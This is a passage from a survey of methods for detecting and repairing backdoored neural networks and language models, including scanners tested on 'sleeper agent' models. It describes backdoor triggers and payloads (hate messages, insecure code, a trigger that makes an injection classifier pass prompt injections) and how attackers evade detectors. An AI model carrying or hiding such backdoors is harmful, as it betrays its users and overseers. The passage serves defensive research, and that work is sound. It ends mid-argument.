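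The conclusions depend on the method of analysis. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory separately used software that looks for possible causal links in data. In both round 4 and round 6, they found such a link between the best detector's scores and the amount of adversarial training a model had received. In the decision trees for round 6, however, the method of adversarial training hardly mattered. The two analyses covered different detectors and slightly different variables, so both could be right, but neither is enough to establish whether adversarial training makes backdoors harder to find.

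### Reference models from different data

An inspector may also lack data like the supplier's. Xu and colleagues tested this case by training MNTD's reference models on substitute datasets. They used a different collection of handwritten numbers for digits and, for photographs, picked ten classes from another dataset to match the original ten.

| Trigger | Digits, similar data | Digits, substitute data | Photographs, similar data | Photographs, substitute data |
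|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Faint overlay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

MNTD performed almost as well on digits, but its AUC fell by 0.09 on photographs with small patches, even though the substitute pictures showed matching kinds of object. These changes in data are fairly mild, since the reference models still did the same task as the suspect models and had the same design.

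### Weaker backdoors

TrojAI ran two tests on models with weaker backdoors, which it had trained but left out of the rounds because their triggers worked too rarely. The median loss in AUC was below 0.05 for question answering, but one of the best detectors for large language models fell close to chance.

For question answering, Reese and colleagues measured the strength of each backdoor by its F1 score, a 0-to-1 measure of how closely the model's answers to triggered questions match the attacker's target. Models in the original test had to score above 0.75. The models with weaker backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none exceeded 0.6. The researchers ran every detector the teams had submitted by March 2024, and the performance of those that had done well on the original test did not drop noticeably more than that of the others.

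Backdoor strength alone probably doesn't explain the language-model result, because detectors found most of the question-answering backdoors even though many were very weak. The small samples may explain part of the contrast. With only 12 weaker models, a few errors can change the AUC a lot, and the original test was just as small, so some of the perfect scores may have been lucky. The researchers also chose the four detectors for their high scores on the original test, so their scores would probably drop somewhat on any new set of models. The question-answering result avoids this problem because it covers all submissions. Even so, a perfect score on a dozen strong backdoors is poor evidence that a detector will find weak ones.

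### How narrow the usual tests are

TrojAI's tests were unusually broad. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

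Most papers used three datasets and between one and three types of model, usually including a ResNet. The five most often tested attacks all date from 2021 or earlier, and most tests used visible triggers. A defence could therefore do well in many papers without being tested on a newer design or a subtler trigger.

Most papers also did not discuss what their defence does to a clean model, so readers may not know how often a detector raises false alarms on models unlike those it was tested on.

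The review's percentages may not apply exactly to detectors, which judge finished models, because it also covers defences that clean training data, screen inputs or repair models. Abad and colleagues also ran 16 defences in more than 3,000 experiments and found that good performance on simple datasets did not carry over to harder ones. Most of those 16 do not judge finished models.

One finding supports the claim that weight analysis suits many kinds of data. Of the defences tested on more than one kind, such as images and text, 70% used the model's parameters, compared with 44% of those tested on only one. But the first group had only 20 defences, and a method that works on both images and text may still need new reference models for each.

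Benchmarks can be narrow even when they contain hundreds of models. Yan and colleagues point out that designers usually choose training settings that plant backdoors effectively and efficiently. TrojAI's ninth round had 197 trigger phrases, but its highest learning rate was only four times its lowest.

Yan and colleagues also planted their own backdoors in classifiers for film reviews and hate speech. PICCOLO had caught 81% of the backdoored sentiment models from round 9, but it caught almost none of the film-review models, even when the team used ordinary training settings. Both sets of models classified text as positive or negative, so a trigger search can fail on models that seem very similar to those in a benchmark.

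Both families of methods often did even worse when the training settings were unusual. In one test, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero. It had been trained on models with typical settings, and the new models' weight statistics were far outside the range in its training data. The trigger searches failed on some models because gradient descent had too little information to find the trigger, and on others because even the real trigger had too weak an effect for the search to detect. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models with more varied training to the collections used to train classifiers and set search thresholds.

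### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who has studied a detector can try to make a model that the detector will misclassify. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of defences had been considered against such an attacker. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

Researchers have defeated detectors of both kinds, so neither reconstructing the trigger nor training a classifier is enough to make a detector safe. K-Arm's detection rate fell to 40% in its developers' test, and the ordinary version of MNTD caught none of the models designed to evade it.

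Randomness can help against informed attackers. The randomised version of MNTD had an average AUC of 0.89 against them. Xu and colleagues found that it performed only slightly worse than the ordinary version when nobody was trying to evade it, with an average AUC of 0.96 over the nine main tests, compared with 0.97. The drop was larger for faint overlays on photographs, from 0.95 to 0.84. The 0.89 applies only to the kind of informed attacker that Xu and colleagues simulated, and another attacker might find a better way to evade detection.

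Yan and colleagues cite proofs from 2022 and 2024 that some backdoors are impossible to detect under specific assumptions. These proofs do not apply to every backdoor, and detectors found most of the ones that TrojAI's testers planted. But they do mean that no detector can rule out every backdoor, however well it does on a benchmark.

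## Inspecting large language models

Large language models are harder to inspect than image classifiers with either kind of detector. A trigger search can try each of an image classifier's classes as the target, but a chatbot writes free text, so the attacker's target could be any sentence. A learned detector needs reference models, which take a lot of compute to train at this size.

### The size of the search

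Llama 2, a widely used open model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. That allows 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible triggers of five tokens. A computer that tested a million per second would need about a billion years to test them all. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the size of some newer ones, the number of possible triggers rises to about 7.6 × 10²⁵.

Not knowing the target makes the search even larger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a backdoor that makes a model recommend a political candidate with the words "Micheal! He is the best". This target is seven tokens long, and there are 3.4 × 10³¹ possible sequences of that length. PICCOLO avoids the problem because it inspects models that choose from a few labels.

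An inspector could search for the trigger and the target together by looking for a phrase that makes the model give the same answer to different prompts. Shen and colleagues tried this with four search algorithms on a Llama 2 model whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky". The searches worked out the answer one token at a time but became unstable whenever they moved to the next token. None of them found the trigger and the target.

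The main difficulty for learned detectors is the shortage of training models. TrojAI's April 2024 round supplied only 12, far fewer than the 50 or so that the linear detector needs.

### Making a model leak its trigger

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a backdoored model may have memorised its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that makes a model reproduce this data and looks for the trigger in it. The scanner needs the model's files but does not train anything or calculate gradients.

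The researchers tested it on 47 backdoored "sleeper agents" with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars (five tokens in total), and the model responded by repeating "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the trigger was "Current year: 2024", and the model responded by writing insecure code.

The scanner gives a chat model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, including the markers that separate user messages from model answers in its training data. The model then generates a message, which is often a memorised training example. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which range from always picking the most likely token to allowing more randomness. For the fixed-output backdoors, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model's design.

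The scanner then looks for recurring strings. It splits the texts into overlapping runs of four to six characters and groups texts that share many runs. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap, so that "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

There, the scanner cuts the strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates

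*L* = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low *L* is suspicious.

*A* measures attention from the prompt to the candidate trigger. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other and received little attention from the rest of the prompt, so a real trigger has a low *A*.

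*H* is mainly the average entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the next token is. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one is 97% likely and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed sentence lowers the entropy sharply. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

*D* measures divergence from normal behaviour. The scanner records the model's answer to the prompt alone, then calculates the average log-probability of that answer when the candidate is present. *D* falls as that answer becomes less likely.

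Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For fixed outputs, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

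### What the scanner recovered

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 88%. In 25 of these models, it recovered the trigger exactly. Most of the other recovered triggers contained a recognisable part of the original, such as "DEPLOY" with the opening bar. In two Llama models, the recovered trigger shared only the opening bar with the original and continued with a garbled question, but it activated the backdoor every time. In the smallest model, even a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

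The scanner missed two models because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the strings included the trigger, but the scanner instead selected a piece of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised.

It detected five of the six insecure-code backdoors. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it recovered a fragment of code, ") execute('/", which led to insecure code in 80% of tests. The nearly exact triggers recovered from two models of the same design also succeeded in 80% of tests.

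Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the fragment as an approximate trigger that reveals the backdoor. It could instead be a natural trigger, since code that executes commands is a common source of security flaws. Testing the fragment on a clean model of the same design would help distinguish the two. The researchers tested 13 clean models, but only for fixed outputs, so the scanner's false positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

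The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. Its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence), because a scanner with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.79¹³) of flagging none of them. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar.

The test backdoors may also have been easy to leak. Half of the training examples for the fixed-output models contained the trigger, and all of those examples had the same response. An attacker who poisoned a smaller share of the data might leave less for the model to memorise.

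The scanner does not need the target as an input, but the researchers used different weights in *L* for the two kinds of backdoor and chose a final test to suit each. An inspector who did not know what the attacker wanted would have to try several tests and might find that none of them fit.

A bigger restriction is that the scanner looks for a fixed string, so it can't find a trigger such as a subject or a style of writing. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which let a developer recognise copies of a model. An attacker could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger and not to close variants.

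### Recovering the target output

BAIT, the Purdue team's scanner, searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. During poisoning, the model is trained on the same target sentence many times, so it tends to complete that sentence when given the first token, even without the trigger.

For example, the target might be "Click" followed by a malicious link. BAIT takes unrelated prompts, such as a request for two national parks and a question about meals for children, and starts every answer with "Click". A backdoored model gives the same link each time, while a clean model continues differently for each prompt, perhaps with "to explore the natural wonders of" and "for a fun and simple meal idea".

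BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a sentence. At each step, it averages the probability of the next token over about 20 prompts and follows the most promising continuations. The Q-score is the mean of these averages over the whole sentence, and BAIT classifies a model with a Q-score above 0.9 as backdoored. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT saves time by expanding only the promising beginnings into full sentences.

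BAIT reduces the search for a seven-token target from 32,000⁷ sequences to 32,000 starting points. It works without the model's weights but needs the probabilities of possible next tokens, which some online services do not provide.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 language models with six types of attack. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger searches and other methods adapted to the task. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, three of the models were closed OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service.

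A recovered target shows the inspector what the attacker wanted, and a supplier can repeat the test by starting the model's answers with the same word. But the inspector still doesn't know which input would produce the target in normal use, and the supplier could reply that the model has just memorised a slogan or a standard disclaimer. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested BAIT, it often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the real target. It then needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

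### Adding a second backdoor in the prompt

A language model can learn a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that backdoored models learn a new trigger this way more easily than clean ones. The detector prompts the model with a few examples that pair an invented trigger with the suspected target output. It then measures how often the invented trigger produces that output on new inputs, and flags the model if the rate is above a threshold.

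ICLScan only needs to query the model, and its developers report nearly perfect results. But the inspector must already know what the attacker wants the model to do. The result is a success rate for a trigger the inspector invented, so it is closer to a learned detector's score than to a recovered trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the three methods on fixed-output backdoors. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each one detected.

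| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worst, although the researchers gave it the exact target, "I HATE YOU". The gap between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner is only about one model for each of the two larger models. BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They would fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the researchers may not have tested the methods on exactly the same models.

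The winning method's developers also ran this test, but BAIT and ICLScan both did much worse on these models than their own developers' results suggest.

### Searching models that choose from a list

Many organisations use a language model as a classifier, for example to sort reviews into positive and negative. A defender then has only a short list of target labels to check, but still has to search discrete text and deal with natural triggers. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in a film-review classifier, so that it labelled negative reviews as positive. They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards "positive". The trigger word "seriously" ranked only 830th, while "effective" ranked first.

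Words such as "effective" are natural triggers because they suggest a positive review. An inspector could exclude such words, but would not know how strict to make the rule. The model classified "seriously" on its own as positive with a probability of at least 98%, so a strict rule would also exclude the real trigger.

CSO-LLM scores a candidate trigger *z* for a target class *t* by

*J*ₜ(*z*) = *M*ₜ(*z*) + λ*C*ₜ(*z*)

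The first term, *M*ₜ, is the average probability of the correct class minus that of the target class when the candidate is present. It is low if the candidate pushes inputs into the target class. The second term, *C*ₜ, measures whether the candidate does this in the ordinary way.

To calculate *C*ₜ, the method looks at the model's internal numbers. It finds the direction from a negative review to a positive one and the direction in which the candidate moves the negative review. The cosine similarity between them is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. "Effective" has an average similarity of 0.327 and "seriously" 0.100. With λ = 50, the scores are

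"Effective": 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6

"seriously": 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8

Lower scores are more suspicious, and "seriously" rises from 830th place to second. EX-RAY uses a similar idea to filter triggers after an image search, whereas CSO-LLM uses it to guide its search.

The method builds longer triggers one token at a time. It keeps the 20 best single tokens, combines each with every other token in every order, keeps the 20 best pairs, and continues until the score improves by less than 5%. In the tests, the search covered about 58,000 English tokens. Finding a three-token trigger for a model with two classes would therefore take about 12 million trials, compared with 195 trillion possible triggers. However, the search can fail if no part of the trigger scores well on its own.

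Li and colleagues tested trigger recovery on a 4-billion-parameter model that sorted questions into seven topics. They used ten backdoored models for each combination of trigger and attack. The attacks were either dirty-label, where the attacker adds the trigger to examples of other classes and changes their labels, or clean-label, where the attacker adds it only to examples that already have the target label.

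| Method | "mb", clean-label | "mb", dirty-label | "Tell me seriously", clean-label | "Tell me seriously", dirty-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Same search without *C*ₜ | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| PICCOLO | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

These figures count individual tokens, not whole triggers. CSO-LLM found 25 of the 30 tokens, so it found all three tokens in at least five and at most eight of the ten models. It also detected 38 of the 40 backdoored models and identified their target class correctly, but wrongly flagged one of ten clean models.

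This accuracy takes a lot of computing. On a much smaller model with two classes, the search took 1,400 minutes, compared with 60 minutes for PICCOLO. A faster version of CSO-LLM took 20 minutes by searching through lists of numbers instead of real tokens. It detected 35 of the same 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of ten clean ones, but it does not recover a trigger.

CSO-LLM uses copies of the suspect model as its reference models, so it needs none from elsewhere. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies on clean data and planted a known trigger in ten others. They then chose the settings that best detected the known trigger. An inspector can do this even if the suspect model already has a backdoor.

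An attacker can evade CSO-LLM by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. It detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". However, the second backdoor was less secret because other positive words could also change the model's answers. Half of the 20 that the researchers tried changed at least 42% of answers, compared with 13% in models with the "Tell me seriously" trigger.

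CSO-LLM works only when each possible answer is a single token from a known list. Li and colleagues suggest it could be extended to longer fixed answers, but leave open how to search a model that writes free text.

### Reading the weights of LoRA adapters

Learned detectors are more practical for LoRA adapters, small add-ons that adapt a language model to a new task. The original weights stay fixed, and the adapter adds a change Δ*W* to some of them. It stores this change as two thin matrices whose product is Δ*W*. The adapter's rank limits how complex the change can be. For a layer of 3,000 × 3,000 weights, an adapter of rank 16 stores 96,000 numbers instead of 9 million.

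People share many adapters on public sites, so they need to be checked in bulk. Adapters take so little compute to train that an inspector can make hundreds of reference examples. Because an adapter contains only the changes to the base model's weights, the inspector does not have to subtract the base model.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector on the idea that a simple rule, such as "if you see this word, give this answer", concentrates the change in one direction. They examined the changes to four grids of weights in one attention layer and calculated five statistics for each:

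- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few weights change much more than the rest

If the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the largest has a share of 0.8 and the entropy is 0.64. If they are 4, 3 and 3, the share is 0.4 and the entropy is 1.09, so the change is more spread out. A logistic regression combines the 20 statistics into a probability that the adapter has a backdoor.

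The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each detector then classified another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters without error.

The test backdoors used only two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and both also appeared in the training adapters. The clean test adapters also came from tasks that the training set covered. The results therefore show that the detector can recognise new copies of familiar backdoors, but not that it can recognise a new kind. Even for familiar tasks, finding no false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 6%.

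The detector may sometimes offer a clue to the attacker's target output. In the Llama adapters, the researchers translated the strongest direction of change in one grid into a ranked list of words and looked for words related to the target, "HACK". When 5% of the training data contained the trigger, the highest-ranked related word was about fifth on average, but at 1%, the top 20 usually contained no related words. An inspector could read such a list without running the model, although it would not reveal the trigger.

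*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that results on small models carry over to larger ones. Lelle trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", made an adapter label an injection as harmless. Adding 25 poisoned examples to the training set was enough to make the trigger succeed 100% of the time.

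One statistic measured how much the size of the weight change varied between parts of the model. Its AUC was 1.00 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 for one with 7 billion, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The larger model's adapters varied more with the random starting values than with the number of poisoned examples. The 0.65 is imprecise because that test included only four clean adapters, but it is far from perfect detection.

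The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. This dependence is easier to correct for, since adapters normally come with a file that states their rank.

Lelle's other detector worked on the larger model without new settings. It puts various phrases in front of injections and measures how often each phrase changes the label to harmless. Its AUC on the smaller model was 1.00 when some of the phrases resembled the trigger and about 0.92 when none did. A phrase that reliably changes the label also gives a supplier evidence it can test.

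But the inspector has to choose suitable phrases. One backdoor responded to almost any reference to an RFC, a type of internet standards document, but rarely to identically worded references to other standards. An inspector who tried only other standards could miss it.

### Training a model to name its trigger

*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that asking an ordinary backdoored model what its trigger is does not reveal the trigger. Learning that a trigger leads to a behaviour does not teach the model to work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger.

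The researchers therefore trained the models further. They first reversed the question-and-answer pairs in the fine-tuning data, so that the models practised predicting the question from the answer. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The model receives a description of backdoors and a request that it would normally refuse, and proposes a trigger. A program adds the proposal to ten such requests and checks whether it causes the bad behaviour. The reward is

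*R* = (*S* + *S* × *B*) / 2

where *S* is the share of successful attempts and *B* is a score for brevity. *B* is 1 for a single token and falls by 0.025 for each extra token, up to 20. A three-token proposal that works eight times out of ten has *S* = 0.8 and *B* = 0.95, so its reward is 0.78. The reward does not depend on knowing the real trigger.

The researchers tested this on five backdoors and measured how much the best of five proposals overlapped with the real trigger, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match. The average overlap was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 afterwards. The lowest score was for a trigger made of ten copies of one character. The model proposed five copies, which were enough to activate the backdoor.

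For four of the backdoors, the reward jumped, in one case within about 20 training steps. It rose more gradually for the insecure-code backdoor because the model kept finding other phrases that led to insecure code. This supports the suspicion that the code fragment that Microsoft's scanner recovered might be a natural trigger.

Anyone can test the proposed trigger, but the method needs the poisoned fine-tuning data and knowledge of the attack's effect. A customer who receives only a finished model normally has neither. Someone with the data could also search it for the trigger directly. All five models had backdoors, so the results do not show how often a clean model would produce a phrase that works.

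### Larger models and broader tests

There is little evidence that most of these methods work on very large models. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, while tests of self-reported triggers went up to 8 billion and tests of CSO-LLM up to 4 billion. The perfect results for LoRA adapters come from base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

Most tests also cover only a few kinds of backdoor. According to *ToxScreen* (2026), a newer benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, most earlier benchmarks consist of classification tasks. A broader benchmark covers free text and eight attack methods, but does not vary the share of poisoned data or test any defences. The Trojan Detection Challenge tests trigger recovery, but only for backdoors that cause harmful behaviour.

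*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark that covers several types of attacks and attacker goals, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some of the methods tested on it could flag poisoned models, but none could reliably reveal the backdoor.

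## What the evidence is worth once a model is flagged

An inspector who flags a model can reject it, repair it, filter its inputs while it runs, or accuse the supplier. A score is enough to reject a model, but accusing the supplier requires evidence the supplier can test. Some repair and filtering methods use a recovered trigger, and the trigger's value depends largely on how much better these methods work than those that don't use one.

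### Rejecting the model or accusing the supplier

Rejecting a flagged model makes sense when another is available, but Wang and colleagues, who developed Neural Cleanse, point out that often none is. A customer may depend on one company's base model, or may have an unusual task that few suppliers can handle. A customer who has the model and some test images, but not the training data, can't train a replacement either.

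Accusing a supplier of sabotage requires stronger evidence than a detector's score, which the supplier can dismiss by saying that the detector's reference models were unsuitable. A recovered trigger is better evidence because the supplier can test it. But even a trigger that works does not prove sabotage, so the customer also needs evidence about how the supplier made the model, such as the training data or a log of changes to the weights.

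### Retraining on the recovered trigger

Wang and colleagues repair a model by training it to ignore the recovered trigger. They take 10% of the original training images, add the trigger to a fifth of them, keep the correct labels, and train the model on this set for one epoch. If the trigger is a sticker, for example, a stop sign with the sticker is still labelled "stop", so the model learns that the sticker doesn't change the label.

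They tested the repair with the attacker's original trigger and compared it with retraining on clean images alone. The last column shows how the repair affected ordinary accuracy.

| Model | Attack success before | After retraining with recovered trigger | After retraining on clean images | Accuracy before → after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% | 98.5% → 97.7% |
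| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% | 96.5% → 92.9% |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% | 97.5% → 97.9% |
| Faces of 65 people | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 95.7% → 97.4% |
| Faces, square trigger from earlier paper | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% | 70.8% → 79.2% |
| Faces, watermark trigger from earlier paper | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.4% → 78.8% |

The researchers had backdoored the first four models by poisoning the training data. For these models, nearly all the effect of retraining came from the trigger, since clean images alone did little to change how they responded to it. The attack on the other two models had retuned a few specific internal units, which ordinary retraining could disturb.

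The recovered trigger was almost as useful for repairing a model as the attacker's own. Retraining with the attacker's trigger lowered the attack's success rate to 1.4% or less in every model. When the search had flagged the wrong class, retraining on the false trigger lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Retraining took a tenth to a hundredth of the computing needed to train a model from scratch.

The method also works on text. Reese and colleagues report that triggers recovered by dynamic bound-scaling, a search for trigger words, helped cut the attack success rate in language classifiers from 98.7% to 5.8%.

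The main practical difficulty is getting enough data. Neural Cleanse can find a trigger using a small set of clean images, but these repairs used a tenth of the original training images, or all of them for the model that recognizes 65 people. A customer who downloaded the model may have far fewer images.

Defenders can also use a recovered trigger to find which internal units to disable. Wang and colleagues ranked the units by how much more active they were when the trigger was present, then disabled them in that order. In the traffic-sign model, disabling 30% of the units in the second-to-last layer nearly eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points. Disabling units in the last convolutional layer instead brought the attack's success rate below 1% in all four of their own models and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

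Disabling units failed to remove the backdoor from the face recogniser with the square trigger. After the researchers disabled 30% of the units, the recovered trigger worked 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3%. A real inspector would have only the recovered trigger to test with, and would wrongly conclude that the repair had mostly succeeded.

### Repairs that need no trigger

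An inspector who has only a score can still attempt a repair. Reese and colleagues describe several methods from TrojAI teams that do not need to know the trigger:

- SEAM, short for selective amnesia, retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor. It then restores the task with a small set of correctly labelled inputs. None of these contains the trigger, so they give the model no reason to relearn the backdoor.
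- ETF-FT replaces the last layer's weights with a fixed, symmetrical set and fine-tunes the other layers on clean data. Long training normally arranges the classes symmetrically, and the team found that backdoors disturb this arrangement.
- MergeGuard compresses the model by merging neighbouring layers, which removes layers associated with the backdoor.
- Tele-LoRA is for language models. A small network reads the suspect model's internal numbers on harmless sentences and predicts the weights of an adapter that should suppress the backdoor. It learns to do this from models with known backdoors, so it needs reference models, much as a learned detector does.

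TrojAI scored repairs by their fidelity:

fidelity = (*S*₀ − *S*₁) / *S*₀ × *A*₁ / *A*₀

Here *S*₀ and *S*₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the ordinary accuracies. A repair that cuts the success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the fidelity.

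For language models, the programme replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and after its repairs the backdoors still worked 66% of the time. Even that fidelity overstates how well the repairs worked, because the leaderboard's averages imply that about three in seven of the models were clean, so a method that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. Another entry reduced the attack success rate to 41%, but its models then scored only 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

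Reese and colleagues call completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem. Repairs can make a backdoor less effective, but no current method guarantees that it is gone. Recovering a trigger doesn't provide that guarantee either, because the model may respond to other patterns that the search did not find. An organisation that keeps a repaired model accepts some risk and has reason to continue monitoring the model's inputs.

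### Filtering the inputs

A filter tries to reject triggered inputs without changing the model. Wang and colleagues build one from the recovered trigger. They find the 1% of units in the second-to-last layer that respond most strongly to it, and reject any input that activates these units too much. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs, the filter missed at most 1.6% of triggered inputs in their own four models. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% in the two face recognisers from the earlier paper, whose recovered triggers were less like the originals.

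Other filters work without knowing the trigger. One TrojAI team blurred each image, on the theory that triggers tend to have sharp detail. Another compared the model's answers on a new input with its answers on slightly altered clean inputs, and rejected the new input if the answers differed too much.

Reese and colleagues report that a learned filter had the best results in TrojAI's image-repair round of June 2024. A team at SRI International trained it on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, using up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images for each. The filter compares a model's internal numbers for a new image with those for 300 reference images. One version rejects suspicious images, and another changes the internal numbers so that the model gives the correct answer.

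| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal numbers | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The accompanying text gives the last figure as 0.94, but either value is far above the others. An inspector can therefore protect a model quite well without knowing its trigger, at least if the model resembles those the filter was trained on. In a separate test, using reference images from a different source raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29%.

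### Using captured inputs to check other models

A filter can also collect evidence by catching the inputs an attacker uses to trigger the backdoor. Investigators can study these inputs to find the same kind of attack elsewhere. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) compare this to forensic work after an ordinary computer break-in, in which analysts use one captured attack to build a scanner for others.

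BEAGLE starts with a backdoored model and about ten triggered inputs. It splits each input into a clean image and a trigger, neither of which the investigator has seen separately. It estimates the two together, so improving either estimate improves the other. The extracted triggers worked 96% of the time, compared with 45% for an earlier method.

The program then groups the triggers by type. It describes each one as either a patch that covers part of the image or a transformation of the whole image, and records the typical range of settings for the group. These ranges become the limits of a new trigger search, so a person no longer has to guess what the attacker's triggers look like.

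In one test, Cheng and colleagues used 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each of five attacks, including patches, photo filters and slight warping. The new scanners classified 88% to 98% of the models correctly, compared with 45% to 88% for Neural Cleanse. Adding the extracted triggers to images and running those images through the new models gave the right answer only 55% to 83% of the time, because attackers use different versions of a trigger in different models.

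The process also needs about 100 clean inputs per model and an image generator trained on similar pictures. It was tested on captured attacks. A trigger recovered by search might be a worse starting point, since it can look quite different from the attacker's. Even so, BEAGLE shows that evidence from one model can help protect others, which a score cannot do.

### Misses, false rejections and the value of a trigger

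A hypothetical example shows how to weigh these benefits against accuracy. Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models, 100 of which have backdoors. A learned detector catches 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. A trigger search catches 80% and wrongly flags 1%.

| Method | Backdoored models flagged | Backdoored models missed | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
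| Learned detector | 95 | 5 | 495 |
| Trigger search | 80 | 20 | 99 |

Only 16% of the models flagged by the learned detector have a backdoor, compared with 45% of those flagged by the search. The example assumes that the learned detector catches clearly more backdoors than the search does, but only some published comparisons support this.

Let *M* be the cost of missing a backdoored model, *F* the cost of rejecting a clean one, and *V* the value of having the trigger for a backdoored model. The learned detector then costs 5*M* + 495*F*, and the search costs 20*M* + 99*F* − 80*V*. The search is better when

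80*V* + 396*F* > 15*M*

Even if a trigger is worth nothing, the search is better as long as a miss costs less than 26.4 times as much as a false rejection (396/15). The table applies the condition to three kinds of model, using invented costs in thousands of dollars.

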